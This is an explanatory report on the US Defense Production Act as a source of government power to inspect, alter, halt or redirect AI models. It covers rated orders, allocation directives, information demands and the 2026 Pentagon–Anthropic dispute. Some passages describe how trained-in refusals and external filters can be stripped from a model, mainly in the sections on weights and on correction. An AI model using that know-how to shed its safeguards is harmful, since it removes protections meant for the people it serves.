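# The Defense Production Act as a source of US government power over AI developers

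## What the Defense Production Act is and what it means to correct an AI model

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (the Act) is a United States statute that lets the president direct private industry for the national defense. Under it, the government can require companies to fill its orders first, allocate scarce goods, pay firms to build new capacity and demand information from them. For most of the Act's history, the government used it with companies that made goods such as bombers, armored vehicles and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccines. President Biden extended its use to artificial intelligence in 2023 with an order requiring AI companies to share safety test results with the government. President Trump repealed that order at the start of his second term. In February 2026, defense officials warned Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, that they might invoke the Act to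 gain wider use of its products without its approval, the Associated Press reported.

One administration wanted information in 2023, and the other wanted a product with fewer restrictions in 2026. Whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to get both depends partly on the Act's text and partly on what it physically takes to examine, alter or halt an AI model.

### Origin and surviving titles

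When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Truman administration lacked most of the economic powers that President Roosevelt had held during the Second World War. The First and Second War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942 had granted those powers, but many of them lapsed after 1945. Truman told Congress that the country urgently needed more military manpower, supplies and equipment, and he asked for a law that would guarantee prompt deliveries of military and civilian goods. Congress enacted the Defense Production Act on September 8, 1950. Its drafters worked from the wartime statutes, according to *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a history for the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress. The 1942 act had allowed the government to give its contracts priority, make companies accept them, allocate materials and facilities, and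 obtain the records it needed for enforcement.

The original Act had seven titles. It let the president requisition property (Title II), fix wages and prices (Title IV), force the settlement of some labor disputes (Title V) and control consumer and real estate credit (Title VI). Congress let all four titles lapse in 1953, so the president can no longer seize property under the Act. The notes in govinfo's *Title 50* (2023), the official text of the code, record their formal repeal in 2009. As a holdover from the economic controls, the banking and financial services committees in Congress still have jurisdiction over the Act, rather than the armed services committees.

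Titles I, III and VII survive, though most of their powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them. Title I lets the president require companies to perform defense contracts ahead of other work (through "rated orders") and direct how materials, services and facilities are used (through "allocation orders"). Title III lets the president pay for new productive capacity with loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains the definitions and various other powers, including the power to demand information (section 705) and the power to set up voluntary agreements with industry.

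### The meaning of "national defense"

Every major power in the Act depends on a link to national defense, so the definition of that term largely determines how far the Act reaches. In 1950 it covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other agency "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned with the national defense." The current text, in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021), covers "programs for military and energy production or construction," military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity." It also includes emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

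Congress expanded the Act's definition of "national defense" in stages. It added military construction, stockpiling and military aid to foreign nations in 1953, and space in 1970. In 1980 it added energy supplies to the Act's declaration of policy, and the definition now includes energy alongside military production. Congress added disaster preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003, after the September 11 attacks, and homeland security in 2009. It may broaden the definition further. The DPA Modernization Act, a bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, would put more emphasis on public health events, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

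Presidents have used the broad authority that Congress gave them. George W. Bush's administration invoked the Act to keep natural gas flowing to California utilities in 2001, and Biden invoked it during the infant formula shortage of 2022. In October 2026 Trump determined that petroleum production and refining were essential to national defense, allowing Title III money to go to oil projects, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects to an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" that lets administrations of both parties subsidize the industries they favor.

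A military program that uses a language model plainly falls within the Act's broad definition of "national defense." A program to protect hospitals or power grids from AI-assisted hacking probably does too, because the Act's definition of critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems. But the definition of national defense only sets the purposes for which the government may act. The wording of each power in the Act determines what the government may demand of a company for those purposes.

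Title I refers to materials, services and facilities. "Materials" includes products, components and technical information ancillary to their use. "Services" includes any effort needed to develop or use a critical technology item, and a critical technology is any technology that the president designates as essential to the national defense. A data center is clearly a facility, and paid access to a model seems to be a service. The model itself, which is a file of numbers, is harder to classify, though it might count as a product or as technical information. Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concedes that Congress wrote the 1950 Act "with steel and tanks in mind" but concludes that, after decades of amendment, it applies to AI.

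### From the president to the departments

The Act gives its powers to the president, who may delegate them. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13603* (2012) delegates the Title I powers to six departments by type of resource. Agriculture covers food, Energy covers energy, Health and Human Services covers health resources, Transportation covers civil transportation, Defense covers water, and Commerce covers "all other materials, services, and facilities." Since the order has no category for software or computing, AI models and the chips that run them fall to Commerce by default.

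The order allows departments to use the Title I powers only to support programs that a designated secretary has found, in writing, to be necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. For military programs, that secretary is the Secretary of Defense. The order also requires Commerce to authorize other agencies to put priority ratings on their own contracts. Commerce has authorized the Defense Department to do this, and the department now includes a rating as a standard clause in virtually every eligible contract. According to Baker, the department uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year. If the military wanted priority access to a language model, the Secretary of Defense would make the written finding and the department would place a priority-rated order under the authority granted by Commerce.

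If the concern is civilian, such as a model that could help someone sabotage a water system, the written finding would normally come from the Secretary of Homeland Security, who covers every program outside the military and energy fields. Departments also receive the Title VII powers they need for their share of the work, including the power to issue subpoenas under section 705 once an official has defined the inquiry's scope and purpose.

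Any president can change these delegations by issuing another order, as Trump did twice in 2026. In March, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) allowed the Secretary of Energy to act independently of Commerce on domestic energy supplies. In September, a second White House order with the same title brought in the Secretary of the Interior. Both changes concern energy, but a president could move AI from Commerce to another department just as easily.

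### Weights, training and limits on use

An AI model of the kind in dispute consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer combines with a user's text to calculate a reply. Software sets these numbers, rather than a programmer choosing them, during a long computation called a training run. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and the software adjusts each weight slightly to improve the prediction. Engineers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations. The developer then trains the model further on a smaller, selected set of material so that it follows instructions and behaves in particular ways.

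All of this needs hardware, data, talent, algorithms and computational capacity, which Baker lists as the inputs of AI development. The finished weights, by contrast, are just files. Many developers keep them on servers that they or a partner control, and customers send requests to those servers without receiving a copy of the model.

Two kinds of limit can stand between a customer and what a model is able to do. Usage restrictions are contract terms that forbid certain uses, such as a clause against mass surveillance. They leave the weights alone, and a lawyer can delete one in an afternoon. Trained-in safeguards are refusals and other habits that training has built into the weights, so that the model declines a request whatever the contract says. Removing those takes engineering. (Developers also run separate filters that screen requests and replies. These sit outside the weights and an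 engineer can switch them off without any retraining.)

The difference between changing a contract and changing a model was central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. AP reported that an order under the Act could require the company to remove ethical restrictions from its contract language, or to adapt the model itself to work without built-in safety limits. If only the contract changes, the model may still refuse tasks that the contract now permits.

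### Four acts of correction

To correct a model is to inspect it, change it, stop it or redirect its use, against the developer's wishes if necessary. The term is neutral about which changes are improvements. A safety regulator might want a model to refuse more requests and a military customer might want it to refuse fewer, and a power broad enough to compel one change would be hard to limit to that change alone. The government would have a correction right only if it could require one of these acts through a court, without the developer's consent. A lot of cooperation between governments and AI companies does not meet this standard, because it lasts only as long as the company finds it worthwhile.

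Inspections of an AI model vary in depth. At the simplest level, an official can question the model through an ordinary customer account. The official can learn much more from the developer's records on training data, safety tests and known failures, most of which an outsider cannot reconstruct. The deepest inspection requires the weights, or supervised access to the machines that run them, so that specialists can study the model's internal calculations and test how it behaves with its safeguards removed. Developers have more reason to resist this last step than the others, because weights are among their most valuable secrets and each new copy is another that could be stolen.

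Changing a model means training it further, or at least altering the instructions and filters around it. An agency that held the weights could try this alone, and removing some refusals is not especially difficult. Doing this without damaging the model's other abilities is harder, and the government would want the engineers who built it to help. However, the Act's priority power does not extend to "contracts of employment," a limit that Neenan and Nicastro describe as a considerable constraint. An order could therefore go to the company but not to its staff, and engineers who objected to the work could resign.

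Stopping a model takes less skill. The government might want to halt a training run or end access to a model already in service, and both depend on control of the servers. If the developer rents its servers from a cloud company, an order could go to that company rather than the developer. Control of servers also has other uses. Baker imagines the government using Title I to secure cloud computing for its own needs in a crisis, which would leave less capacity for everyone else without shutting down any particular model.

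The government redirects a model when it has the model serve different users or purposes without changing its weights. This mostly involves contract terms that determine who may use the model, for what, and who gets served first when capacity is short. It is the least technical of the four acts, unless a safeguard trained into the model blocks the new use, in which case redirecting the model also requires changing it.

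All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model, which is often untrue. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and thieves may copy weights that a company meant to keep private. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can then run the model without the developer. These copies keep running even if the government orders the developer to shut down its servers. Safeguards added to the original do not reach them, and a holder with modest skill can train away the safeguards they came with. License terms may still forbid some uses, but the developer can enforce them only against people it can find and sue. The government could try to order every holder it can identify inside the United States to act, but that would not affect copies abroad. Inspection is the exception, since any government laboratory can examine published weights without an order. For the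 other three acts, an order must reach the developer before the weights leave its control.

Which of these acts can the government compel under the Defense Production Act, and how securely?

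## How priority orders and allocation orders work

Any power to change, stop or redirect a model would most likely come from Title I. Its main provision, section 101(a) (50 U.S.C. 4511(a)), lets the government put defense contracts first, make companies accept them, and allocate materials, services and facilities. The Commerce Department implements these powers through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (15 CFR part 700), regulations that specify what a government order must contain and when a supplier can turn one down.

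### The three powers in section 101(a)

The priority power changes the order in which a company does its work. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, it covers any contract that the president "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense," except a contract of employment. He does not have to declare an emergency or find that there is a shortage. Law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, considers this authority well established and likens it to jumping a queue. The government would buy the same access to a model as every other customer, but the developer would have to handle the government's requests first.

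The president may compel acceptance of a contract only "for the purpose of assuring such priority." This power extends to any person he finds capable of performing the contract, willing or not. Baker points out that the provision is ambiguous, because "performance under contracts" suggests contracts that already exist, while "acceptance" suggests new ones. Commerce's regulations follow the second reading and require suppliers to accept new orders, with exceptions. It is also disputed whether a company must accept an order for a product it does not make.

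The allocation power is the broadest of the three and does not depend on a contract. The president may allocate "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary or appropriate. Baker, a former military appeals judge, calls this language "broad, if not breathtaking," and observes that government and industry have had almost no occasion to test what "manner," "conditions" and "extent" mean. Before Congress amended the section in 1991, the president could allocate only "materials and facilities." The amendment added services, which matters for AI because paid access to a model is probably a service.

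### What section 101(b) limits

Section 101(b) requires the president to make two findings before he uses these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting the material's normal distribution so badly that civilians suffer "appreciable hardship." In its 2026 report on the bill to renew the Act, the Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition for using Title I at all. If that were right, the government could not place a rated order for model access until the president had found that the model was scarce.

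The subsection requires the findings only when the government uses its powers "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market." An order that moves the military to the front of one supplier's queue does not control general distribution, so it does not require them. Congress added the subsection in 1952 and revised it in 1953, when it kept the priority and allocation powers for defense production but largely ended their use in the civilian economy.

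Section 101(c), which deals with domestic energy supplies, supports this reading. There Congress expressly required findings before the government could demand "priority performance of contracts or orders," which shows that it could state that condition when it wanted to. The Defense Department also could hardly place some 300,000 rated orders a year if each one needed a presidential finding of scarcity. However, the limit in section 101(b) applies to "the powers granted in this section," so a set of priority orders large enough to control a civilian market would need the findings too. Baker simplifies in the other direction by describing section 101(b) as a limit on the allocation power alone.

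Section 101(b) leaves a further gap because it mentions only materials, while section 101(a) lists materials, services and facilities separately. If access to a model is a service, on a literal reading the president could control its distribution to the public without finding that it is scarce or that civilians would suffer hardship. A developer would therefore have more protection if a court classed its model as a material. In March 2020 President Trump made the section 101(b) finding for "health and medical resources" and then authorized the health secretary to control their distribution in the civilian market, "including applicable services." That does not settle the point, because his lawyers may have thought the finding should cover services or may have seen no harm in being careful.

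### What a rated order contains

Congress has required since 2009 that every agency with delegated Title I powers issue rules for their use. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules that would apply to AI. An order becomes a rated order only if it has four elements, which appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) and in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019):

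- a priority rating, such as DO-A1
- a required delivery date
- the signature of someone with authority to place rated orders
- a statement that the order is for national defense use and that the supplier must follow the regulations

A rated order must give a specific delivery date, and "as soon as possible" does not count. This requirement takes some adapting for AI, because customers usually buy continuous access to a model rather than a shipment. The regulations provide for similar arrangements. If a rated contract lets the government order from a supplier from time to time, each request must carry its own delivery date and counts as rated from the day the supplier receives it.

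The letters at the start of a rating show how urgent the order is. A DO order takes precedence over unrated work, and a DX order takes precedence over both DO orders and unrated work. According to Baker, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can approve a DX rating, which the department reserves for the most urgent orders. In 2003, for example, the government gave a DX rating to GPS receivers for British forces in Iraq. The symbol after the hyphen identifies the program the order supports. A1 stands for military aircraft, A2 for missiles and space, and A7 for defense electronics and communications equipment.

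A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 working days for a DX order. It must answer in writing and give reasons if it refuses. For emergency preparedness, the government can shorten these periods to as little as six hours if a disaster has struck or twelve hours if one is imminent. If a supplier accepts an order and later finds that it will be late, it must tell the customer immediately and give a new date.

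Ratings also pass down the supply chain. A company that receives a rated order must place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill that order, and those suppliers must do the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a manufacturer with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system, which must put the same rating on its order for semiconductors. A company that has never dealt with the military can therefore be bound by a rating that began several contracts away. Small purchases are exempt, and in 2024 the bureau raised the threshold from $75,000 to $125,000.

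When two rated orders conflict, the supplier first applies the rules itself. DX orders come before DO orders. If the ratings are equal, the order with the earlier delivery date comes first, and if those dates match, the order received first does. A supplier or customer who still can't resolve the conflict can ask Commerce or the agency that placed the order for "special priorities assistance." Commerce can then take official action to resolve the problem, and it can change or cancel a rating, according to the eCFR's *Changes or cancellations of priority ratings and rated orders*.

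### When a supplier must accept, must refuse or may refuse

Section 700.13 of the regulations requires a supplier to accept every rated order it receives and fill it regardless of its other commitments, unless an exception applies. The supplier may not charge more for a rated order, or impose different terms, than it would for a comparable unrated one.

A supplier must sometimes refuse the delivery date the government requests. It may not accept a date it cannot meet, although a conflict with unrated or lower-rated work does not justify refusal. It may not accept a DO order for a date that would interfere with a DO or DX order it has already accepted, or a DX order for a date that would interfere with a DX order it has already accepted. If it receives several orders of equal rank on the same day and cannot fill them all, it must accept those with the earliest delivery dates and reject the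 rest. In each case, it must still offer to fill any order it turns down by the earliest date it can.

A supplier may refuse an order altogether on five grounds, provided that it does not discriminate among customers:

- The buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item the supplier does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the larger of the quantity or the share of production that it sold in those two years.
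- The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself. This ground does not apply to orders from the US government.
- Filling the order would violate another Commerce regulation or order under the Act or related statutes.

The ground about items for a supplier's own use could matter to AI developers. If a company trained a model, used it only for internal research and never sold access to it, the company could cite this ground to decline a rated order for the model from the Defense Department. If it had sold access to even a few customers, it could refuse only the part of an order that exceeded what it had sold.

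Commerce can override any of these exceptions in a particular case, because the rules on refusing a date and the five optional grounds all apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce." A developer that still wanted to refuse after such a direction could not rely on the wording of the regulation alone and would have to argue that the Act itself does not allow the demand.

### Payment, penalties and protection from lawsuits

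The government has to pay for what it orders. Baker notes that the Act does not require a company to accept a contract below fair market value, but he adds that it is unclear how fair value would be set in an emergency. In its 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that suppliers do not have to cut their prices for rated orders or offer better terms than comparable customers get. A developer's published prices would therefore be a simple starting point for pricing an order, but a custom service that nobody else buys would be much harder to price.

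Willfully disobeying Title I, or an order under it, is a crime under section 103 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4513), punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but an executive might worry about the prison term. The government can also ask a federal district court for an injunction under section 706, and a company that defies the injunction risks much larger penalties for contempt.

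A developer that puts a Pentagon order ahead of its commercial customers may break its contracts with those customers. Section 707 protects it from damages or penalties for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order" under the Act, even if a court later holds the order invalid. This gives companies a reason to comply first and challenge an order afterwards, because complying in the meantime would not make them liable for a displaced customer's losses.

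Baker doubts that the shield covers torts, meaning civil wrongs such as negligence. Section 707 does not mention them, and he expects courts would want an explicit statement before displacing state tort law. A developer could argue that the section's word "damages" is not limited to contract claims. The question matters more for an AI model than for steel plate. A developer could not know in advance whether following an order would protect it if a military user relied on the model for a task the developer considered unsafe and a bystander was hurt. Baker sees the same uncertainty wherever the government asks for something that a company does not ordinarily make or that relies on new technology.

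### A rated order for a developer with full servers

Suppose a developer's servers can handle 100 units of work at a time. Commercial customers with ordinary contracts use 60 units, an earlier DO-rated contract uses 20, and the developer uses the remaining 20 to train its next model. The Defense Department then sends a DO-A7 order for 30 units of access to the current model, starting on December 1.

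The developer has 15 working days to answer, and it cannot refuse on the ground that its servers are full. It has to find 30 units by December 1. If it can install or rent more machines by then, no customer has to lose capacity, because a supplier must rearrange its schedule only when it cannot otherwise meet the date. If it cannot, the 30 units will come out of the 60 that commercial customers use. The earlier DO contract keeps its capacity because the new order has the same rating and arrived later. The scheduling rules do not rank unrated customers, so the developer can choose which of them to cut off or slow down. It bills the government at its usual rate, and section 707 should protect it if the displaced customers sue.

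It is less clear whether defense contracts take priority over the developer's own training run. The Act puts them ahead of "any other contract or order," and a company's internal project is neither, so a developer could argue that it does not have to pause the run. The government could reply that a supplier may refuse a delivery date only if it is unable to meet it, and that a company using 20 units for its own project is able to.

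This would not matter for the 30-unit order, but it would for a second DO order of 50 units. Only 30 units of unrated commercial work would be left, so the developer could meet the date only by pausing its training run. If the order cannot displace the run, the developer must refuse the date and offer a later one. Under a DX order for 50 units, the developer would have to free the other 20 units by either pausing the run or delaying its DO contracts.

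If the developer rents its servers and needs more capacity to fill the order, it must pass the rating on to the cloud company. The cloud company must then put that request ahead of its unrated orders, which might delay work for a retailer or a hospital that has never used the developer's model.

The developer could still refuse the order if the department would not pay its regular price or asked for a service the developer does not perform. Whether the developer's usage restrictions count as regular terms of sale is in dispute. If the developer accepts, the department gets access to the model that other customers use, with the same weights and trained-in safeguards. So an ordinary rated order redirects a model's capacity toward the government, but it does not let the government inspect, change or stop the model.

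### Set-asides, directives and allotments

An allocation order reaches further than a priority order, but Commerce has limited its own use of the power by regulation. Under the eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, the department may allocate only if rated orders cannot meet defense needs, or if relying on them would cause a severe and prolonged disruption to normal economic activity. It may not ration goods or services at the retail level, and it must spread the burden fairly among suppliers so that no company gives up a disproportionate share of the civilian market.

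Before allocating anything, Commerce must draw up a plan that explains the shortage and the objective, lists what the department will allocate and who supplies it, and assesses the effect on the civilian market. If the department wants to control the general distribution of a material in that market, the Secretary of Commerce must make the section 101(b) findings in writing and the president must approve them. This rule, like the statute, refers to a "material" and does not mention services.

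There are three types of allocation order:

- A set-aside requires a company to reserve materials, services or capacity for rated orders that the government expects to place. Commerce could use one to make a cloud company keep part of a data center free for military work.
- A directive requires a company "to take or refrain from taking certain actions in accordance with its provisions." The regulation's examples are orders to stop or reduce production of an item, to stop using certain materials, services or facilities, and to divert them from one purpose to another.
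- An allotment sets the maximum quantity of a material, service or facility that may go to a specific use. With an allotment, Commerce could cap the computing power available for a particular kind of work.

Directives are the type most relevant to correction, because a government that wanted to halt a model would probably rely on the example about stopping production. The definition is very broad on its own, but a directive is still a kind of allocation order. It must therefore serve an allocation of materials, services or facilities, and Commerce must be able to point to a shortage that rated orders could not solve. A directive that only told a developer to make its model refuse fewer requests would be hard to describe in those terms.

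A company has fewer ways to refuse an allocation order than a rated order, because the regulation lists no optional grounds for refusing an allocation order. A company that cannot comply fully must notify Commerce immediately, explain why, and comply as far as it can until the department changes or cancels the order. Companies may not raise their prices or change their terms in response to an allocation order. The allocation rules do not provide for payment, since the government might not be buying anything. Commerce can address an order to named companies or bind a class of companies by publishing it in the Federal Register. Every order must have a start date and an end date.

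### How often the government has used each power

The government routinely uses priority ratings. Baker gives the Defense Department's annual total and also lists ratings for hurricane and flood response, the levee system around New Orleans, preparations for the 2009 H1N1 flu, weather satellites and the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center. Rozenshtein adds that the government regularly uses the priority power to buy software and IT services. A rated order for access to a language model would therefore extend an existing practice to a new product.

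The most public use of the priority power came during the pandemic. In the second half of 2020 the Trump administration used it 18 times to direct raw materials to the makers of vaccines and treatments. Baker considers this too little and too late, citing a CNN report from that July about health workers who still lacked masks, gloves and gowns. The Biden administration then used priority ratings to help Merck manufacture Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. In March 2021 Congress appropriated $10 billion for pandemic work under Titles I, III and VII. Much of what companies did in this period depended on cooperation. Ford and General Motors, which did not make ventilators, partnered with companies that did.

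The government has used allocation orders much less than priority orders. During the Korean War it used them to ration aluminum, copper and other metals between military and civilian production. Baker, writing in 2021, could find only one use since then, a standing arrangement that designates civilian aircraft for military service in an emergency. Rozenshtein also counts the pandemic orders that redirected medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. The two differ partly over what to call allocation. Baker describes the Biden administration's approach as "soft" allocation because it used priority contracts to direct supplies without having to invoke the allocation clause.

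The allocation power is back in use. On July 30, 2026, President Trump determined under section 101 that certain recoverable minerals were scarce and essential to the national defense, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A week later, the Commerce Department published a directive covering tungsten scrap and "black mass," the shredded remains of lithium-ion batteries. From August 27, 2026 to August 27, 2027, US companies must sell all their monthly output of these materials to buyers in the United States unless Commerce grants an exception, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026).

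Under this directive the government decides which customers a private company may sell scrap to, without buying any itself or requiring that its own orders be filled first. An order to redirect a model would work the same way. The precedent has limits for AI, because scrap metal is clearly a material and the president had found it scarce. A court would have to decide whether the same power extends to a service that a developer can copy onto more machines whenever it can get them. Commerce is asking the public whether to add other materials to the order, with comments due by November 4, 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

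## Four views of what the Act gives the government over AI developers

Officials, lawyers and researchers hold four views on what power the Act gives the government over AI developers. Some think the government can use it to direct developers, and others value it mainly as a way to get information from them. A third group thinks the government can have its orders for an existing product filled first but cannot demand a redesigned one. A fourth thinks the Act is the wrong law for governing AI. Several people hold parts of two views, partly because most were arguing about one use of the Act, either the reports President Biden required in 2023 or the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic in February 2026.

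### The government can direct developers

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted access to Claude for every lawful purpose. A senior Pentagon official said that an order under the Act would make the company allow military use of its tools "if they want to or not," according to Michigan Public (2026).

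The officials' main argument was about who should decide how the military uses AI. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI*, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that Congress passes laws on surveillance, the president signs them, agencies write the regulations, and the department complies. He called it undemocratic for any one company to dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed." When President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, he wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to your Commander-in-Chief," according to Republic World's *Why Trump-Anthropic Row Puts US' Defense Production Act In Spotlight?* (2026).

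Trump also said the company was putting troops in danger. Michael gave examples of decisions he did not want a vendor to control. A hypersonic missile launched from China might leave the military 90 seconds to take it down, and a drone swarm might move too fast for a person to react. He said the department needs guardrails, but that companies selling to it should tune them for lawful military use.

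The military's reliance on one supplier made the problem more urgent. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed to reports that Claude was then the only leading language model authorized for the Pentagon's classified networks. Lazarus (2026), in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*, reported that removing it could take months. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reported that defense leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realized how indispensable Anthropic was and that they might lose access. A supplier in that position can limit military operations by withholding its consent. Supporters of a broad reading can reply that Congress passed the Act so that the country's defense would not depend on a company's consent.

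The allocation power is broad, which gives this position some legal support. Rozenshtein criticizes Hegseth's threat but grants that the power's wording arguably favors the government if it only wants different contract terms.

Some government statements also suggest that the government has broad power to make companies accept contracts. Baker wrote in 2021 that the websites of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security "seem to take the view" that companies must accept new contracts even for products they do not ordinarily make. He saw a hint of the same view in Executive Order 13603, which delegates the president's power to "require acceptance and priority performance of contracts."

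A government worried about AI safety could use the same broad reading to restrict models. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, describes how Title I could in theory support a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet its licensing requirements. It could also order developers that do not meet them to put other work ahead of potentially dangerous models.

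The paper also points out that the exemption for products a company does not supply comes from Commerce's regulations, and it reads the exemption as not limiting a president who issued the order himself. It considers this use of Title I unlikely and more aggressive than any before, so it supports only part of the case for directing developers.

### The Act is mainly a way to learn what developers are doing

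The Biden administration used the Act to collect information from AI developers. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, described the 2023 reporting requirement as a survey in which companies would tell the government every time they trained a new large language model and share their safety data "so we can review it" (quoted in Bullock and colleagues). In January 2024, as the reports were starting, the administration was also seeking broader rules outside the Act by considering legislation and working with other countries and the European Union, according to Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

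In his 2021 brief for CSET, Baker had already called this power, section 705, "clearly written" and strong, and thought it could matter as much for AI as the priority and allocation powers. Officials could use it to follow AI research, forecast technical milestones and get early warning of a breakthrough. They could also find out which American companies can make an item that now comes mostly from abroad, and then use Title III to pay for new capacity. The Commerce Department had not assessed the American AI industry since 1994.

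Baker suggested that the government reserve the allocation power for an emergency, such as a war or a decisive AI breakthrough by another country, but said it could gather information immediately. He expected controversy, especially because many AI companies have no history as defense suppliers. He wanted the government to test the limits of section 705 before a crisis, and he called for a debate about what further safeguards companies should have when they hand over information.

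Bullock and colleagues rank the Act first among the existing powers that could help the government oversee advanced models. They find the main public arguments against the 2023 requirement weak. Some critics said AI was not a national emergency, but section 705 does not require one. Others said a law about production could not support safety rules. Bullock and colleagues reply that safety testing belongs to sophisticated manufacturing as much as molding the parts does.

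The Commerce Department had also studied security under section 705 before, in a 2018 assessment of the supply chain for the C-17, a military transport plane, that included more than ten pages about spending on physical security and cybersecurity. But Bullock and colleagues concede that Biden's use of section 705 was aggressive by historical standards, because past surveys covered an industry at one point in time and his order required reports indefinitely.

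Bullock and colleagues also describe how the government could influence AI development by agreement. Under section 708, the president can approve voluntary agreements among companies, and a company that acts under one gains a defense against antitrust suits. AI developers could use such an agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities or do safety research together. They could even agree to pause, or to limit how quickly they increase the size of their training runs. Bullock and colleagues think these agreements could substitute for licensing until Congress passes a law, though only if companies were willing to take part.

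### Priority for existing products, but no redesign

Baker is confident that the Act lets the government ask companies questions, but much less sure that it lets the government order products they do not ordinarily supply. If Congress meant companies to accept such orders, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law."

He takes no position on whether such a requirement would be good policy. He worries that it would come closer to the government takeover of industry that the US Chamber of Commerce has warned about, and that it would raise questions about who is liable when an unfamiliar product fails. He also expects unclear law to cause delay, because companies and officials would have to argue about it during an emergency. In the pandemic, the government seems to have settled these questions case by case.

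FEMA's guidance for contractors fits this narrower reading better than the position Baker attributed to the agency in 2021. In the guidance, FEMA tells a business to accept a rated order if the material or service is "normally sold by that business" and the business can meet the delivery terms. A developer could argue that it does not normally sell a retrained version of its model with fewer safeguards.

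Joel Dodge, an attorney who directs industrial policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, reaches a similar conclusion from the Act's history. He told AP that the government had never used it to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. Either demand on Anthropic would therefore have been unprecedented. He also worried that if Anthropic gave in to threats, the government might try to control other private companies in the same way.

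The government's priority orders during the pandemic support Dodge's account. Bullock and colleagues note that those orders served the power's traditional purpose of stimulating production of particular goods, not preventing or regulating it.

Courts may give weight to such a history. Rozenshtein cites the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming power of vast economic or political significance to show clear authorization from Congress. He argues that a demand becomes harder to defend the more it differs from a demand for priority access to an existing product.

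Baker and Dodge draw the limit in slightly different places. Baker's doubt is about products a company does not ordinarily supply, while Dodge also objects to the government rewriting terms of service. A Pentagon lawyer could accept Baker's doubt and still argue that Claude without Anthropic's usage restrictions is the same product on different terms. It would be much harder to argue that a retrained model is the same product.

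Dodge still supports the Act. In *Economic Security Is National Security*, he urges Congress not to retreat from the Act's "historic role as a flexible tool" for keeping the economy stable. He can support using the Act across many industries while denying that it lets officials decide how a company designs its product.

### The wrong law for governing AI

Critics who think the Act is the wrong law for AI have different reasons, and some do not want Congress to write a new law. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) argues that Biden's 2023 order exceeded the Act. She reads the Act as a way to secure goods and services needed for national defense, and AI was not in short supply. The order also cited problems such as bias, fraud and lost jobs, which she considers too remote from national defense. She adds that burdensome reporting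 slows American developers in their competition with China.

Mehra doubts that Congress would do better. When she wrote, its members had introduced more than 120 AI bills, and only a handful had become law. She expects a broad AI law to give wide discretion to federal agencies, which would then rely on the largest developers for expertise and might write rules that startups could not afford to follow.

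Mehra rejects the Act as a general law for AI and wants presidents to use it more narrowly, for defense. An order would need a concrete link to national defense, a specific threat and measures that meet a tangible defense need. Within those limits, she thinks a president could require companies to disclose security vulnerabilities that a foreign adversary might exploit. She would also let the president require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks on defense networks or critical infrastructure. That would let the government tell a developer how to change its model, which is more than most other critics of the 2023 order would want.

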